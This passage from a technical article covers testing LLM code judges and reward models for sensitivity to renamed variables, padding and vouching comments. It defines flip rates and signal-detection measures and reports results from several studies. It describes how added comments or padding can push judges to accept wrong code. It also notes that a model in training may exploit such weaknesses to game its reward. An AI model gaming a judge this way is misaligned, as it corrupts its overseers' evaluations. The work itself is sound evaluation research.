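| `for` to `while` | move `i++` to the end of the loop body | The body contains `continue`, which now skips the `i++` |
| Split a condition | `if (a && b)` → `if (a) if (b)` | The statement has an `else`, which now belongs to the inner `if` |
| Swap operands | `a > b` → `b < a` | Both sides are calls with side effects, which now run in the other order |
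| Move an increment | `i++` → `++i` | The surrounding expression uses the value, as in `x[i++]` |
| Rewrite an assignment | `b = -10` → `b = b - 10` | `b` was not 0 beforehand |

Hort and colleagues describe a published tool that moved the declaration of a loop variable `i` into the first of two loops, even though the second loop still used `i`, which was no longer in scope there.

Professional tools make similar mistakes. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 bugs in which the automatic refactoring commands of three popular Java editors broke a program. The refactored program did not compile in 185 cases, and it compiled but behaved differently in the other 41. These counts come from bug reports, so they do not measure how often refactoring fails, and bugs that leave a program compiling are probably underreported.

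Gheyi and colleagues illustrate the silent kind with an editor command that moves selected code into a new method. The original program printed `x[0]`, the first item of an array, if a condition `c` held, and "ok" otherwise. The editor moved the `if` into a method `g` and passed `x[0]` to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the new program read `x[0]` whether or not `c` held, and crashed because the array was empty. Even experienced developers of the editor did not understand the problem from the first user report.

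A language model can also do the rewriting. *CodeMorph* (2025) found that a model could tailor its changes to the particular code, whereas conventional tools follow fixed patterns. But the model's version may not behave like the original, so every output needs checking.

### Checking that behaviour survived

For some rewrites a tester can do better than testing. Two Python programs with the same syntax tree do the same thing on every input, unless they inspect their own source text or line numbers. A few lines of code can therefore verify any change to comments or whitespace:

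```python
import ast

def same_tree(a, b):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

For a renamed program, the tester translates the new names back and compares the trees. This catches the collision above, because `b` has no single original name when it stands for both `best` and `current`. It does not catch names inside strings.

Padding and structural rewrites change the tree, so the tester has to compile both versions, run them on the same tests in the same sandbox with the same time limit, and discard the rewrite if any result differs. The tester must compare the outputs, not just whether each program passed, because a program that was already wrong still fails its tests if a rewrite breaks it completely. For example, the faulty `longest_run` returns 1 on `[1, 2, 2]`, so its renamed version must also return 1. If the renamed version crashes instead, its label is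 still "incorrect", but the bug is much easier to spot, and the judge will seem to have improved.

The tests must also run the code that changed. Gheyi and colleagues confirmed each of their 41 silent changes with a single unit test that passed before the refactoring and failed after it. They say many developers' own test suites would miss such changes because they barely run the refactored code. Extra random inputs help, and they are easy to add because the original program supplies the expected output for each one.

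Discarding failed rewrites leaves mostly short programs without unusual features, as does dropping code that will not run. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting the share of rewrites that compile and publishing the validity checker. Studies should also report the share of compiling rewrites that fail the behaviour check.

### Comments that make claims

Adding a comment is the safest edit, since it leaves the syntax tree unchanged. But a comment can give the judge a claim about the program, which a renamed variable does not. Moon and colleagues added four kinds of comment. One was "correct code". Two others presented the author as an expert or as a beginner ("I'm new to coding"), with the wording of each drawn at random from ten templates. For the fourth, they had a language model write two or three lines that misdescribed the program's purpose.

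These comments are claims about the code, so results on them should be reported separately from results on program changes. Suppose one judge changes 12% of its verdicts when a comment vouching for the code is added and none when the variables are renamed, and another judge does the reverse. Both average 6% across the two tests, but deleting comments before judging would fix only the first judge's problem.

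A change of verdict is also harder to justify when the only edit is to turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A human reviewer who reads that the author is a beginner might fairly look harder at the code, though not call it wrong for that reason, and a false description of the task makes code less readable, even if it doesn't make it incorrect. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because names can make claims too. A variable called `verified_result` suggests that the code has been checked, much as a comment might, so names added in renaming or padding should be neutral.

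Moon and colleagues removed all the original comments before adding their own. This keeps the original comments from interfering, but it also makes the added comment the only one in the program. None of their variants adds a comment without a claim in it. Adding one of the same length in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from the claim in the comment and how much from having a comment at all.

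### What else changes along with the form

A rewrite can change a verdict for a reason other than the one being tested, most commonly a change in length. For example, replacing every variable name in `longest_run` with a random string of 24 letters would lengthen the function from about 245 characters to about 560 (not counting the comment), so the test would measure the effect of length as well as renaming.

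Padding makes programs longer, and the relative increase can vary unintentionally between languages. Moon and colleagues adjusted their padding to the typical program length in each language, but the added function was still 64% as long as the average Python program, compared with 19% to 22% in the other four languages. If padding had a larger effect in Python, this difference alone could explain it. Long inputs may also be truncated. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, limited inputs to 2,000 tokens. That is sensible for short functions, but padding at the start of a long program could push the end past such a limit, so the judge would not receive it.

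A tester can separate the effects of length and content by writing several kinds of padding with the same number of tokens, such as an uncalled function, unused variables and a neutral comment. If they all change the verdict equally, length is the likely cause. The tester can also check whether position matters by moving the padding from before the solution to after it.

Renaming variables can also introduce unusual token sequences. A common word such as `current` is often a single token, while a random string of the same length splits into several tokens that rarely occur together. These sequences might affect a judge's assessment even if it never relied on what the old name meant. In their study of code translation and completion, Wen and colleagues tested plain names (`v0`, `v1` and so on) separately from random strings. Both remove the meaning of the original names, but only the random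 strings add unusual token sequences. Swapping the names `best` and `current` throughout the function adds no new words at all, but makes both names misleading.

Researchers disagree about whether to use strange-looking code. De Koning and colleagues exclude it, replacing names only with synonyms, such as `result` for `total`. They argue that unnatural code may confuse a model even though it would never occur in practice. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) measured the cross-entropy of its rewrites, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text on average, and confirmed that they did not make the code less natural. Requiring natural code is right for a judge that will only review ordinary human code, but too lenient for one that supplies rewards, because training can lead a model to styles that no person would write. Testing a judge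 that supplies rewards requires both natural and unnatural variants, with separate results for each.

Minified code gives the results that are hardest to interpret, because minifying changes comments, layout and names together. If the verdict changes, any of the three could be responsible. Making one variant for each edit and one with all three solves this.

The rewriting tool can make changes beyond the intended one. Python's `ast.unparse`, which turns a syntax tree back into code, drops every comment and applies a standard layout. A program that has gone through it with new names therefore differs from the original in names, comments and layout. Putting the original through the same function without renaming anything gives a fair baseline.

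Testing rewrites one at a time can miss effects that appear only when they are combined. For most of the language models that De Koning and colleagues tested on repairing buggy Java code, renaming alone rarely lowered the success rate, but renaming together with a structural rewrite often did. Their nine rewrites allow 512 combinations, and they limited the analysis to three at a time. *CodeMorph* observed that the order of rewrites also matters. Padding added before renaming gets renamed too, while padding added afterwards keeps its ordinary names.

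### Wrong versions, and the grid

All the rewrites so far test invariance. To test discrimination, the tester also needs edits that *do* change behaviour while barely changing the text.

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate slightly altered programs that give different outputs. It borrows from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small bugs to find out whether a test suite detects them. The method makes one small change at a time, such as `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=`, `and` to `or`, `continue` to `break`, or 1 to 0. It runs each altered version on a given input and keeps those that finish without error and give a different output from the original. From these it picks the version whose executed lines are most similar to the original's, which rules out trivial bugs such as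 returning on the second line.

Running the altered programs is essential, because many small edits do nothing. These are some of the possible edits to `longest_run`:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| `i > 0` → `i >= 0` | None |
| `current = 0` → `current = 1` | None |
| `best = 0` → `best = 1` | Wrong only on `[]` |
| `and` → `or` | Returns the length of the whole list |
| `current += 1` → `current -= 1` | Returns 1 for every non-empty list |

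The first edit looks like an off-by-one error because it makes the program compare the first item with the last one. But `current` is 0 at that point and becomes 1 whichever branch runs, so the output doesn't change. A tester who labelled this version incorrect would penalise judges for rightly accepting it. The third edit carries the opposite risk, because a tester whose test suite had no empty list would label that version correct. Yang and colleagues test on a single input, which is enough for asking models to predict one output. To judge correctness, the tester needs the full test suite, and should keep bugs of varying subtlety and record the pass rate of each.

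The bug goes in first and the rewrites come afterwards, so that the correct and the faulty program receive exactly the same new names and the same padding. Every form then exists in a correct and an incorrect version, which makes a grid. A reasonable set of rows would be:

| Form | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Original names, standard layout, no comments |
| Original comments | Accurate comments restored |
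| Compact | Whitespace cut |
| Plain names | Names carry no meaning |
| Minified | Whitespace cut and plain names |
| Random names | No meaning, rare tokens |
| Padded | An uncalled function |
| Neutral comment | As many tokens as the padding |
| Restructured | `while` instead of `for` |
| Vouching comment | A claim that the code is correct |

Ten forms in two versions make 20 programs per task, and 200 tasks give 4,000 verdicts. Two programs in the same column behave identically, so any difference between their verdicts comes from form. Two programs in the same row differ only by the bug, so the difference between their verdicts shows how well the judge tells correct code from faulty code in that form. The hardest comparison is diagonal, between a correct program in an unattractive form and a faulty one in a tidy form, which a judge may have to make when choosing from a best-of-N list. *Bias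 in the Loop* criticises earlier studies for often examining one kind of cue in one setting, or using protocols that can't be compared. A shared grid would avoid both problems.

Moon and colleagues' data already include one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 problems per language, with the same set of changes applied to both. The incorrect solutions contain real mistakes, which planted bugs may not resemble. But the two solutions to a problem were separate submissions, so they may differ in length, style and method as well as correctness. Planting a bug in a correct solution avoids those differences. Where possible, testers should use both kinds of incorrect solution and keep the results separate, because a judge that catches a swapped operator may still miss a misunderstanding of the task.

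## Measuring how much a verdict depends on form

Testing a judge on many programs, each written in several forms, produces thousands of verdicts. Testers usually summarise them by overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the test results, but accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. In an invented example, a judge assesses 400 programs, half of them correct, and then assesses the same programs with the variables renamed.

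| | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 148 of 200 (74%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Incorrect programs rejected | 172 of 200 (86%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Renaming turned 24 wrong verdicts right and 24 right verdicts wrong, so accuracy did not change. But 48 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 12%. When the judge read the unchanged code twice, only 12 verdicts (3%) differed.

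### Accuracy, shifts and flips

The *signed shift* is accuracy on the rewritten code minus accuracy on the original, in percentage points. Moon and colleagues report it separately for correct and incorrect code, which here gives +12 and −12. A rise on correct code with a fall on incorrect code means that the judge has become more lenient, and the reverse means that it has become stricter. If both fall, it has become worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. Averaging the two shifts here would give zero and hide the increase in leniency.

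*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* instead uses one signed number, the share of programs the judge accepts minus the share that pass their tests. In the example, this difference goes from −0.06 to +0.06. It shows leniency well, but a score of zero doesn't mean the verdicts are right. A judge that accepts five programs out of ten scores zero even if a different five pass the tests.

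To compare groups, such as judges or programming languages, Moon and colleagues use the *mean absolute deviation*, which averages the sizes of the shifts and ignores their signs:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |A_k - A_0|,$$

where $A_0$ is accuracy on the original code and $A_k$ is accuracy after the $k$-th change. A rise and a fall can no longer cancel, but neither can random noise. If 3% of the verdicts on 200 programs flip at random between runs, the expected shift is about one point in size even when the rewrite has no effect. A deviation of one point would then be no evidence of a problem.

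The flip rate compares verdicts program by program:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(\text{task}_i, T(c_i)) \neq J(\text{task}_i, c_i)\big].$$

This measure detects changes that the accuracy measures miss. If the 48 changes were spread evenly, with 12 programs newly accepted and 12 newly rejected in each class, every accuracy figure would stay the same, even though about one verdict in eight had changed. However, a judge that gives every program the same verdict still scores zero, the best possible score.

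*Worst-case accuracy* gives the judge credit for a program only if its verdict is right on all $K$ versions:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k} R_{ik},$$

where $R_{ik}$ is 1 if the verdict on version $k$ of program $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. This suits a judge that supplies rewards, because a model in training may find whichever version fools the judge. But the figure falls as the tester adds versions, even if form has no effect. A judge that errs at random on 2% of readings has a worst-case accuracy of 98% with one version and about 82% with ten. The fair comparison is with ten readings of the same version.

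### Subtracting run-to-run noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on identical code. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts a program in its original form, and $q$ the probability that it accepts the rewritten form. If the two readings are independent, the chance of a flip is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2.$$

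The fraction on the right is the average of two repeat rates, one for the original and one for the rewrite. Each is how often two readings of the same code give different verdicts. Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves the excess due to form, which equals the average squared change in the probability of acceptance. The tester therefore needs repeat readings of the rewritten code as well as the original. If both repeat rates in the example are 3%, the excess is 9%. Because the judge is consistent on each form, most of that excess must come from programs whose verdicts almost completely reversed, not from small changes across all 400.

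Real judges can be much noisier. *Bias in the Loop* gave three judges the same pairs of programs twice, with the same prompt. A GPT model picked the same program both times in 85.1% of code-generation pairs, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, did so in only 58.6%. A 12% flip rate would therefore be unremarkable for either judge.

A tester can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. That does not always make the output repeatable, and Moon and colleagues still averaged three runs for the commercial models. A temperature of zero can also hide small effects, because a program whose chance of acceptance drops from 90% to 60% will probably get the same verdict as before. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, therefore took eight samples per item at a temperature of 0.7.

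Some models also output the probability of each word, so a single run can show shifts too small to change the verdict. In one easy pair from *Bias in the Loop*, a note praising the wrong program cut the probability of the right choice from 0.977 to 0.594 but left the verdict the same.

### Testing whether a change is real

Because the judge reads the same programs in both forms, the significance test should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the verdicts that changed and checks whether they favour one direction. In the example, 24 verdicts went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, so there is no evidence of an effect on overall accuracy. But among the correct programs, all 24 changes were towards acceptance. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in eight million tries.

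This test assumes that the programs are independent, but ten versions of one solution are not. Testers usually correct for this by treating each task as the unit of analysis. They can draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recompute the measure each time, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* used 424 correct programs but counted them as 281 independent groups, because it kept each Python problem together with its Java translation. A tester who checks many forms and many judges also needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

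A judge may depend on form even when a test finds no significant effect, because the test may have been too small. To support a claim of invariance, the tester should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then show that the likely range of the change lies inside that limit. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* set its limit at five points. Showing reviewers the results of running a task's examples lowered their rejections of correct code by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.7. The interval excludes zero but lies within the limit, so the effect is real but small by the study's own standard.

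### A moved threshold or lost discrimination

In the example, renaming made the judge more lenient without making it worse at separating right programs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two things separately. It treats the judge as if it reduced each program to a single quantity, the evidence that the code is correct, and accepted the program whenever that evidence exceeded a threshold. Over many programs the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for correct code and one for incorrect code. The distance between their peaks, in units of their spread, measures discrimination:

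$$d' = z(\text{share of correct code accepted}) + z(\text{share of incorrect code rejected}).$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The verdict threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{share of incorrect code rejected}) - z(\text{share of correct code accepted})\big].$$

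A positive $c$ means the judge is strict. In the example, $z(0.74) = 0.64$ and $z(0.86) = 1.08$, so $d'$ is 1.72 before and after renaming, while $c$ moves from +0.22 to −0.22. If renaming had instead lowered the two shares to 66% and 78%, $d'$ would have dropped to 1.18 and $c$ would hardly have moved.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalent formulas and shows how accuracy fails to separate sensitivity from criterion. On a benchmark that tests whether models know when to call a software tool, two models had balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over both classes) of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it in most cases.

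*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Adding a long account of how an assistant had supposedly verified its choice lowered the models' accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 and raised the share of good recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. Their $d'$ did not fall, so the added text had raised their threshold for accepting a recommendation without making them worse at telling good ones from bad.

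Whether a rewrite moves a judge's threshold or weakens its discrimination determines which uses of the judge are still safe. A moved threshold makes absolute grading unreliable, since a program may now pass because of its variable names. It also makes comparisons between programs in different styles unreliable, because the rewrite adds apparent evidence to only one of them. Comparisons between programs in the same style remain reliable, because both get the same addition. Lost discrimination makes all three uses less reliable.

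$d'$ can be misleading because its formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions, with an estimated ratio as low as 0.52. With a ratio of 0.6, loosening the judge's threshold so that it accepts 26% of incorrect programs instead of 14% lowers $d'$ by 0.17, even though the curves have not moved. If the judge gives scores or probabilities, this assumption can be avoided by using the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a random correct program scores higher than a random incorrect one.

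Near-perfect rates are also a problem because $z(1)$ is infinite. The standard correction replaces $k$ successes out of $n$ with $(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)$. For a judge that rejects every incorrect program, this gives a $z$ of 2.81 with 200 programs and 1.98 with 20, so sample size alone changes $d'$ by 0.8. Chen and colleagues' models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout, so the rise in false rejections is firmer evidence than the steady $d'$.

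Changes in $d'$ are also harder to detect than changes in $c$. The formula for $c$ contains a factor of one half that the formula for $d'$ lacks, so with separate samples of right and wrong items, the standard error of $d'$ is twice as large and a change in $d'$ has to be twice as big to reach significance. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three models check mathematical solutions after the models had already checked and repaired another one. The threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, but the change in $d'$ was not significant in any of them. Most of their estimates were of a small gain in discrimination, which the study could neither confirm nor rule out.

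### Scores from reward models

For a reward model, the tester can measure the effect of a rewrite directly in points. Since raw scores have no absolute meaning, a useful yardstick is the gap between right and wrong solutions to the same task:

$$\text{relative shift} = \frac{\text{mean of } r(T(c)) - r(c)}{\text{mean of } r(c_{\text{right}}) - r(c_{\text{wrong}})}.$$

In this invented example, padding adds 0.8 points to any program.

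| Task | Right, plain | Wrong, plain | Gap | Wrong, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | **0.7** |
| C | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | **2.6** |

The mean gap is 1.0, so the relative shift is 0.8. The large gap on task A pulls up the mean, which keeps the relative shift below 1 even though the padded wrong solution outscores the plain right one on tasks B and C. The tester should therefore also count how often a wrong program in a favoured form outscores a right one in a plain form.

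Padding both programs in each pair would leave the right one ahead. But if padding added 0.8 points to wrong solutions and nothing to right ones, the wrong solutions to B and C would outscore the right ones even when every program was padded. The tester should therefore calculate the shift separately for right and wrong code. It also helps to average the absolute changes, because a rewrite that raises half the scores and lowers the other half can have a mean shift of zero.

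### Lists and rankings

For a judge that picks one program from a list, *top-1 accuracy* is the share of lists in which its first choice is correct. The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the length of the list. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five programs, each with exactly one correct program, so guessing gives $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) = 32.08\%$. Top-1 accuracy does not reflect changes below first place or a switch from one wrong first choice to another.

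For whole rankings they use *Kendall's tau-b*, which checks the order of every pair:

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{\sqrt{u_{\text{judge}} \times u_{\text{tests}}}}.$$

Here the judge ranks $n_{\text{same}}$ pairs in the same order as their pass rates and $n_{\text{opposite}}$ pairs in the opposite order. It ranks $u_{\text{judge}}$ pairs without a tie, and $u_{\text{tests}}$ pairs have different pass rates. The score ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

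Ties are common when the judge compares programs two at a time and the tester ranks them by number of wins. Suppose programs A, B, C and D are listed from highest to lowest pass rate. The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. The win counts separate only three of the six pairs, all in the right order, so $\tau_b = 3/\sqrt{3 \times 6} \approx 0.71$.

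Tau-b gives every pair the same weight, which can be misleading for best-of-N selection. Swapping the best two of these four programs lowers a perfect score to 0.67, and so does swapping the worst two, but only the first swap changes which program the user gets. Tau-b also ignores the size of score differences. If the list includes both a program and its renamed copy, their pass rates tie. A judge that scores one above the other increases $u_{\text{judge}}$ without adding to $n_{\text{same}}$, so its tau-b falls, as it should.

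### Controlling for order and prompt wording

A tester who always puts the renamed program second cannot separate the effect of renaming from the effect of order. Running every pair in both orders solves this, but the tester should report the results for each order as well as their average.

*Bias in the Loop* shows why the average is not enough. It used the 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers in *CodeJudgeBench*, which cover writing code, repairing code and predicting test outputs. The code stayed the same throughout, but the prompt gained a note about each candidate. The study tried eleven pairs of notes, and counts candidate order as a twelfth source of bias. One note described candidate A as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and B as the original draft. The notes always described A in the same way, whether or not A was right, so they carried no information about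 correctness. These are some of the results for code writing:

| Judge | Note about candidate A | Accuracy when A is right | Accuracy when B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Long, detailed response | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
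| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Long, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The preference for A changes a great deal even though the averages hardly move. For Qwen3-4B, $d'$ for the choice between A and B is 1.14 without a note and 1.13 with the "refined" note, so the note changed the judge's threshold for choosing A but not its ability to tell the right answer from the wrong one. The effect was largest on hard pairs. On hard repair tasks, the note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.0% to 61.6% when A was right and lowered it from 54.5% to 36.7% when B was right. On easy ones, neither figure moved by more than about three percentage points.

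Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing from the start, and with the "confident tone" note it chose A about 92% of the time. Its agreement with itself across two runs rose from 58.6% to 86.1%. A judge that ignored the code and picked A at random 92% of the time would agree with itself in about 85% of cases, so the rise is no sign of better judgement.

The GPT model was more accurate, but its accuracy also changed with the notes. The "refined" note raised its accuracy on code writing from 80.0% to 89.2%. On test outputs, a note about rich formatting and trivia lowered it from 77.5% to 61.0%. To save money, the study reports this model's results only with the right answer in position A, so the gain could come from a stronger preference for A, as it did with the smaller models.

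What a prompt asks for can also shift a judge's threshold. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed the same programs under two prompts, one asking only for a verdict and the other also for an explanation and a fix. Of 2,537 paired verdicts on correct code, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection under the longer prompt and 22 changed the other way. False rejections rose by a net 5.4 percentage points, or 2.2 after the study corrected faulty labels. Acceptance of buggy code barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise found that attempts to bias a model's answers mainly shifted its threshold, and concluded that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt.

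A tester should therefore repeat the whole comparison under several wordings. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five. One of their comparisons was significant for only one of three models under the main wording, but in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and wording. At least one wording should reverse the question, for example "Does this code contain a bug?" alongside "Is this code correct?". A model that favours the word "no" will look lenient on the first question and strict on the second. Dong and colleagues used this method on 16 models that seemed reluctant to act, and found that a preference for "no" explained the reluctance in four.

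Finally, a judge may give no usable verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B chose A or B in only 44% of cases. It often failed to choose because it kept writing until it reached the length limit, and the accuracy figures exclude the cases without a choice. If a rewrite changes which programs get a verdict, accuracy can shift without any verdict changing. Testers should report the share of usable answers for each form, and check whether the conclusion holds when they count every missing verdict first as a rejection and then as an acceptance.

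## How prompted judges respond to renamed, padded and commented code

Moon and colleagues published separate results for correct and incorrect code for every judge, language and change in their study, so readers can tell whether a change made a judge more lenient or stricter overall, or worse at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. They released the study in May 2025, and a version with two more judges appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

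Moon and colleagues used 200 pairs of correct and incorrect programs in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). People had submitted the programs to beginners' contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming website. For the incorrect programs, Moon and colleagues chose ones that gave wrong answers and left out those that failed to compile, which are too easy to spot, or that broke a time or memory limit. They then renamed the variables, added an unused function, or added one of four kinds of comment.

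Six general models judged all 2,000 programs: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates are out of date. The patterns in their errors still matter, because few other studies report enough detail to separate a judge's threshold from its discrimination.

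The judges differed widely even on unchanged code. Averaged over the five languages, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct programs and rejected 59.5% of the incorrect ones, while the small Llama accepted 20.9% and rejected 90.1%. Moon and colleagues report only such percentages, so the values of $d'$ (discrimination) and $c$ (threshold, positive for a strict judge) in this section were calculated from them using the formulas given earlier.

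### Renaming

In their main test, Moon and colleagues replaced each variable name with 24 random letters. Accuracy changed by 4.3 points on average, and in 80% of cases the judges became more likely to accept the code. They rejected fewer incorrect programs in 27 of the 30 combinations of judge and language, but accepted more correct programs in only 21. For the four commercial judges, renaming reduced rejections of incorrect code by 6.5 points on average and raised acceptances of correct code by 2.3.

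These are the averages over the five languages:

| Judge | $d'$, original names | $d'$, renamed | $c$, original names | $c$, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.35 | 1.22 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.23 | 1.18 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.24 | 1.07 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

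Every judge became more lenient, but a shift in threshold alone does not explain all the results. That explanation fits Gemini 2.0 Flash fairly well. On the Python programs, its acceptance of correct code rose from 79.7% to 84.3% and its rejection of incorrect code fell from 63.5% to 51.8%, while its $d'$ fell only from 1.18 to 1.05. GPT-4o's threshold hardly moved, but on the Java programs its acceptance of correct code fell by 1.7 points, its rejection of incorrect code fell by 7.5 points, and its $d'$ fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more lenient and also got worse at telling correct code from incorrect code, with its $d'$ falling from 1.21 to 0.94 in C++.

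None of these drops is firm evidence on its own, because with 200 programs of each kind, each value of $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.14. Their consistency is more persuasive, since $d'$ fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of commercial judge and language. Those 20 results are not fully independent, because each judge contributes five of them. Part of Claude's drop could also come from evidence curves of unequal widths, but that explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o because its threshold moved so little.

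Probably, then, long random names cost most of these judges a little discrimination, which renaming every candidate in the same way would not restore.

Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 letters, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the only judge and only the Python programs. One-letter names made the judge stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient on both correct and incorrect code, and the effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest the judge may treat longer names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication.

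Loss of meaning can't explain this pattern, because one random letter is as meaningless as 24. Names in contest programs often carry little meaning anyway. The program that Moon and colleagues use as an illustration has variables named `a`, `b`, `c`, `d` and `i`. The longer program text or the unusual token sequences could be responsible. If the pattern holds for other code, this judge would be harder on `longest_run` with one-letter names than with 24-letter names, though most human readers would find the 24-letter version worse.

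### Padding

Moon and colleagues found that adding one unused function changed accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no clear direction. They suggest that the extra length makes code look better while the irrelevant function makes it look less coherent, and that these effects cancel out.

The full results show that some of the cancelling comes from averaging over judges that respond in opposite directions. After padding, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs in all five languages, by 2.9 to 7.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more in all five, by 1.9 to 5.3 points.

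Padding had its largest effect in Python, where the mean deviation was 4.0 points, compared with 3.6 in Java and 2.1 in C++. The added function was also longest relative to the program in Python. But relative length explains at most part of the difference between languages, because the padding added only about 22% to the length of the average Java program.

To test larger amounts of padding, Moon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Python programs with up to eight unused functions.

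| Functions added | Mean length of correct programs (characters) | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.67% | 63.50% | 1.18 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 558 | 81.57% | 56.81% | 1.07 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 579 | 82.83% | 60.33% | 1.21 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 981 | 85.00% | 49.75% | 1.03 | −0.52 |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.17% | 44.89% | 1.06 | −0.66 |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.33% | 46.65% | 1.16 | −0.66 |

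With eight functions, the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0%. It still separated correct from incorrect programs about as well as before ($d'$ went from 1.18 to 1.16, with no trend in between), but its threshold for accepting either kind was lower.

Even so, adding eight unused functions made an incorrect program look more correct by about 0.43 on the $d'$ scale, more than a third of the average gap between correct and incorrect code. If the judge ranked programs by how correct they looked, a random correct program would rank above a random incorrect one about 80% of the time without padding, and about 70% of the time if only the incorrect one were padded.

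This reading is tentative because, with a standard error of 0.14, the experiment could miss a moderate loss of discrimination. The experiment also covers only one judge, which already leaned towards acceptance after a single added function. By contrast, one unused function lowered GPT-4o's average $d'$ from 1.35 to 1.20 and made it stricter, so eight functions would not necessarily have made it lenient. Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of the padding's content.

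### Added comments

Most of the added comments had larger effects than the changes to the program itself. For example, one program should count the primes up to 300 but prints 0, because it checks whether each number is divisible by 1 and so rejects them all. A judge marked it incorrect, then correct after Moon and colleagues added a comment attributing it to a code expert.

GPT-4o's results, averaged over the five languages, show how much the four kinds of comment differ:

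| Comment | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 59.5% | 1.35 | −0.43 |
| "correct code" | 92.8% | 48.5% | 1.43 | −0.75 |
| Expert author | 87.8% | 57.4% | 1.36 | −0.49 |
| Beginner author | 81.3% | 65.9% | 1.30 | −0.24 |
| False description | 62.0% | 76.7% | 1.04 | +0.21 |

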